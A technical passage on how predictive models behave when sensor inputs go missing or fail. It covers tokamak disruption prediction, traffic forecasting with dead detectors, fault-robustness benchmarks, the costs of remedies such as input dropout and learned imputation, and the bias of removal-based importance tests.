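A flexible model can also learn to compensate for a crude substitute if that substitute appears in its training data. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021) proves that for almost every way of filling gaps, the best predictor on the filled-in data is as good as any predictor can be. For example, if a missing first reading always becomes 0, all the incomplete examples lie on the line $x_1 = 0$, and real readings are almost never exactly 0. A model can then learn one rule for that line and another for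 everywhere else.

The theorem describes what is possible with unlimited data. Inputs can go missing for any reason, as long as the same reasons apply in use. The theorem does not cover a network trained only on complete data, because that training has no examples of the rule for the line. It does imply that missing inputs do not always have to be guessed accurately. *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data* (2026) similarly notes that the most accurate imputation need not give the most accurate classification, and favours training the two together.

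### Zeros in a fusion reactor's last measurements

A tokamak is a machine that uses magnetic fields to confine the hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly escapes confinement, which can damage the machine. The disruption also produces heat and electrical disturbances that can disable sensors just before a prediction matters most.

*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) tested how such failures affect four models. Each model used 150 milliseconds of 18 signals from the British tokamak MAST to predict the plasma current 100 milliseconds later. The models were trained on 200 runs of the machine without artificial gaps and tested on 50 others.

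The table shows results for an LSTM, a network that reads a time series step by step. Its error on unaltered data was 0.50, on a scale where always predicting the mean gives an error of 1.

| Missing part of the time window | Substitute | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| First 60% | Zeros | 0% |
| Random 50% of values | Zeros | +57% |
| Random 50% of values | Last valid value | about 0% |
| Final 10% | Zeros | +212% |
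| Final 10% | Last valid value | +1.7% |
| Final 20% | Last valid value | +15% |
| Final 50% | Zeros | +212% |
| Final 50% | Training mean | +279% |

With zeros in the final tenth of the window, the error was 1.55, so the network did worse than if it had ignored its inputs and predicted the mean. Repeating the last valid value across the same gap almost eliminated the damage, so at that length very little of it came from lost information, although Gupta attributes it to the unique information in the last time steps. Zeros also did the same harm whether they covered 10% or 50% of the window. A current of zero is a meaningful reading, since the sensor would show it after the plasma had collapsed.

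Lost information matters more when gaps are longer, and no simple substitute for the missing values restored the LSTM's accuracy in those cases. XGBoost, a boosted-tree model that received summary statistics of each signal, lost at most 37% of its accuracy when the end of the window was missing. The comparison between the two models is rough, because Gupta altered the summary statistics directly instead of deleting values from the time series.

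The best substitute also depended on the task. Gupta turned each model into an alarm that sounds when the predicted current drops far enough. With unaltered data, the LSTM's alarm detected 52% of the disruptions in time. It detected none when zeros replaced the last quarter of the window, and all of them when the training mean replaced it.

Detecting more disruptions with missing data than with complete data should raise suspicion. All 50 test runs ended in a disruption, so the study could not measure false alarms, and an alarm that always sounded would also have scored 100%. Gupta also chose the alarm thresholds on the test data and trained each model only once.

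Gupta then replaced whole groups of signals with zeros. Zeroing the plasma current input raised the error by 140% for the LSTM, 89% for a transformer, 73% for XGBoost and 28% for a convolutional network. Other sensors provide much of the same information. When the main current sensor failed on another tokamak, Alcator C-Mod, its operators calculated the current from magnetic pickup coils and detected disruptions as reliably as before. The models also received pickup coil signals but had not learned to use them as a backup.

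### Dead sensors that spoil forecasts for working ones

A missing input can also harm predictions for other inputs. In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) studied traffic detectors on Californian highways. Their joint forecaster, SOFTS, converts each detector's recent history into a list of numbers, pools these lists into one summary of the network, and uses the summary in every forecast. If a detector fails and the software substitutes its average traffic, the false reading enters the summary and affects the forecasts for all the other detectors.

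To measure this, the researchers kept half the detectors working throughout and scored only the forecasts for those. They switched off random detectors in the other half. For comparison, they used a model that forecasts each detector from its own history alone, so failures in other detectors cannot affect its forecasts.

The table shows errors when the entire second half had failed, scaled so that the reference model's error is 100. The regression figures are calculated from the percentage reductions that Shabanpour and colleagues report.

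| Condition | PEMS03, 358 detectors | PEMS04, 307 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| All detectors working | 57 | 37 |
| Half failed, filled with training means | 107 | 64 |
| Half failed, readings estimated by regression | 66 | 51 |
| Half failed, learned completion | 58 | 36 |

On PEMS03, the joint forecaster went from much better than the reference model to slightly worse. The reference model never used the failed detectors' information, so losing that information does not explain why the joint forecaster did worse. Learned completion, which estimates the missing detectors' internal vectors from those of the working detectors, brought the error almost back to its original level. Nearly all the increase in error on both networks therefore came from the substitute values.

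The researchers used only two training seeds, and the software was always given a record of which detectors had failed. The failures were also scattered at random, whereas a power cut can disable every detector along a stretch of road, leaving none nearby from which to estimate the missing values. On a third network, PEMS08, the method's advantage over the reference rose from 40% to 49% after half the detectors failed, and completion alone does not easily explain this increase.

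A model's vulnerability to missing sensors also depends on how much it gains from combining them. On a network of 321 electricity meters, the joint forecaster was only about 4% better than the reference, and learned completion of the missing inputs made no measurable difference. An operator can measure this gain before any sensor fails by comparing a joint model with separate ones on complete data.

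### Accuracy on complete data is a poor guide

Two other benchmarks from 2026 tested whether the most accurate models are also the most robust to faults. Both included faults other than missing values, since a broken sensor often keeps sending numbers.

Virtual sensing estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from sensors that are easier to install, such as a tyre's temperature from the car's other readings. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tested six architectures on nine datasets. It applied ten kinds of fault, such as slow drift or a reading stuck at one value, to one sensor at a time, at 20 levels of severity.

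ModernTCN, a convolutional network, was the most accurate model on complete data for six of the nine datasets. It was also the most sensitive to faults, which raised its average error to 2.1 times its normal level, compared with 1.3 times for XGBoost. Stuck readings were the most harmful fault on average. Each model had at least one combination of fault, sensor and severity under which it did worse than a constant prediction of the training mean. Datasets had up to 33 sensors, which gave each model many chances to fail this test, but the result still matters because an operator cannot choose which sensor fails.

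*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) tested forecasts of air quality, wind power, transformer readings and road traffic under eight sensor faults. One fault removed up to half of the time window from every sensor at once. On the traffic data, a transformer model called PatchTST had the lowest error without faults but the second-largest increase in error with them. ModernTCN did better than PatchTST on the traffic data with faults, so it is not fragile in every task, despite its poor result in virtual sensing.

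The harm from missing data depended partly on what the model had to predict. When models forecast every sensor in the transformer data, missing or frozen readings did the most damage. When they forecast only the oil temperature from the same inputs, noise and other distorted readings usually did more. One likely reason, which the benchmark does not test, is that a gap across all the sensors removes the recent history of every target, while a model with a single target needs only that target's history.

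These studies inject artificial faults into real recordings so that researchers can compare a faulty input with the correct one, but this does not show how often such faults happen. Windmann and colleagues recommend checking a model against a system's own recorded failures before relying on it.

### What the remedies cost when nothing is missing

The table compares the main remedies by the mean squared error of each linear model in the example of two thermometers with independent errors. For random input dropout, one of the two readings is missing from half the training examples.

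| Method | Weight on each reading when both are present | Error, both present | Error, one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, gap filled with the mean | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.30 |
| Random input dropout, gap filled with the mean | 0.57 | 0.082 | 0.22 |
| Training for the worst deletion | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Separate model for each pattern | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.091 |
| Imputation from the other reading | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.091 |

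Dropout and worst-case training both fit a single set of weights to work with either one reading or two. They raise the weights to compensate for the possible loss of a reading, so the model responds too strongly when both are present. A flexible network that can detect which inputs are missing could avoid this compromise by learning a separate rule for each case.

*Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) compares imputation with reduced models, which are classifiers trained only on the inputs available for each case. The reduced models were consistently more accurate, sometimes by a large margin. Accuracy doesn't change when all inputs are present, because the full model is still used. Reduced models require more training and storage, since 18 inputs can be present or missing in 262,144 combinations. Developers can limit this by training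 reduced models for common combinations and using imputation for the rest.

Later evidence is less favourable to reduced models. *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data* (2026) compared them with a single full model when predicting death and prolonged use of a ventilator. The full model came with an estimate of how the missing measurements might change a patient's risk score. Its performance rose smoothly as more measurements became available, while the reduced models' performance fluctuated markedly, especially with few inputs.

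Wearable sensors provide a stronger counterexample. In *ActivityNarrated*, Ray, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 22 people wearing up to 15 motion sensors and trained a network to describe what each person was doing. The scores below are the percentage of detected activities for which the network ranked a correct description first among about 151 candidates.

| Sensors available in use | Trained on all 15 positions | Trained only on the available positions |
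|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Head, left thigh and right wrist | 31.8% | 22.9% |
| Right wrist | 29.8% | 17.2% |
| Head | 22.2% | 11.5% |

Training only on the wrist sensor removed the mismatch between training and use, but it also discarded the movement data from the other 14 positions. The full network shares many of its parameters across positions, so it can learn about wrist movements from the rest of the body. A decision tree loses no such benefit when it is trained on only a patient's age and blood pressure, without a third measurement.

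This network also does not need substitute values, because it accepts movement data from any set of positions, along with a text prompt that lists which ones are present. That removes one cause of harm, though the comparison does not show how much it contributes. The scores leave out activities that the network failed to detect, which could hide part of the loss when few sensors remain.

**Worst-case deletion.** In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained classifiers to withstand an opponent who deletes up to $K$ inputs from each example. For a linear classifier, the opponent removes the $K$ inputs that contribute most to the correct answer, so the classifier has to spread its weight across many inputs. If the two thermometers always agree, this loses no accuracy, because weights of (½, ½) are as accurate as (1, 0) when both are present. Accuracy can fall when inputs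 contain separate errors or differ in quality, since the classifier may then have to put too much weight on a poor input. Random failures are also usually less harmful than the worst one, so the training may protect against a case that rarely happens.

Brandt and colleagues trained a transformer with random input dropout, giving it random subsets of its sensors and setting the others to their training means. When one sensor failed and the software replaced its reading with the training mean, the error rose by 3.4% on average. The model had the smallest relative increase of any model on all nine datasets.

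But input dropout raised the transformer's error by about 27% even with all sensors working. The error in estimating heart rate, for example, rose from 6.9 to 12.1 beats per minute. A missing sensor would have to raise an ordinary transformer's error by more than about 31% before input dropout gave a lower error.

The next table compares input dropout with two other ways of training the same transformer. It covers all ten kinds of fault, most of which produce misleading readings that are not flagged as faulty. The percentages come from geometric means over the nine datasets.

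| Training method | Change in error, no faults | Change in average error under faults |
|---|---|---|
| Random input dropout | +27% | +10% |
| Adversarial training | +33% | −3% |
| Pretraining to repair simulated faults | +20% | −11% |

Input dropout therefore helps mainly when something detects the faulty sensor and replaces its reading. The version tested was also severe, removing about half the sensors from a typical training example, whereas the test removed only one. Dropping fewer sensors during training might do less harm, but the study did not test this.

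Training on a variety of simulated faults can do less harm to accuracy on fault-free data. Windmann and colleagues trained forecasters on seven kinds of fault, related but not identical to those in the test. The average change in squared error on fault-free data ranged from −0.013 to +0.005 across the four datasets, where typical errors were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The training consistently reduced the damage from faults on traffic data, but on air quality and wind power data it helped with some training seeds and hurt with others.

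**Learned imputation.** The completion method of Shabanpour and colleagues was as accurate as the original forecaster on complete traffic data, because the software skips the completion step when no detector has failed. The method adds about a third to the number of parameters and roughly doubles the computation in training. The researchers had to train the forecaster on both complete and filled-in inputs, because forecasters trained only on filled-in inputs did worse when every detector was working.

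They also tested whether training alone explained the benefit, by switching off completion in the trained model and filling in missing detectors with training means. The error on PEMS03 rose by 33%. This result does not rule out input dropout as an alternative, because the forecaster had never been trained with means in place of missing detectors.

Imputation depends on relationships between inputs staying the same. If two thermometers agree in training but someone later moves one outdoors, estimates of its missing readings based on the other will be wrong, and nothing in the network's input will mark them as estimates.

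### Removing an input to measure its importance

Removing an input to see how much it matters creates the same problem as a broken sensor. When the first thermometer's reading went missing, the output of the model with weights (50, −49) changed by 100. That change measures how the model reacts to a combination of inputs it has never seen, not how much the thermometer contributes to ordinary predictions.

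In Gupta's ranking of plasma signals, replacing the plasma current with zeros raised the LSTM's error five times as much as the convolutional network's. This doesn't show whether the LSTM relies on the current more or responds more strongly to a current of zero.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove this ambiguity by retraining. Their test, called remove-and-retrain, has four steps:

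1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with an importance method.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with blanked pixels, so a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs. Blanking the pixels that a good importance method ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than blanking pixels at random.

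Three common methods, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did no better than random choice on this test, and sometimes did worse. Methods that averaged squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, or measured how much the gradients varied between copies, did much better. Retraining also showed that much of the information in images is redundant, since a new network trained on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels blanked at random still reached about 64% accuracy.

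The test measures whether the removed pixels contained information that a new network could not find elsewhere, which may not be what an operator wants to know. As with the two equal thermometers, it can miss an input on which the deployed network depends entirely. The shape of the blanked area can also reveal what was in the image. If a method marks the outline of a bird, blanking those pixels leaves a bird-shaped patch that the new network can learn to recognise, so the method could fail the test because it found the right pixels.

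In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of photographs without retraining the convolutional network that classified them. The network often switched to unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle", whose images resemble a grid of black squares. Explanations based on such removals partly describe the network's response to black squares. The paper calls this missingness bias.

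The bias was much smaller in vision transformers, which can run with some of an image's patches left out. Like the network for wearable sensors, these models need no substitute for missing input. Leaving out patches still changes the input, so some bias can remain.

The substitute value should therefore depend on what the score is for. An analyst needs realistic replacement values, or a model that accepts incomplete inputs, to find out what a network uses in ordinary operation. To predict the effect of a sensor failure, the analyst should instead use whatever value the operating software will insert, even if it is an unrealistic zero.
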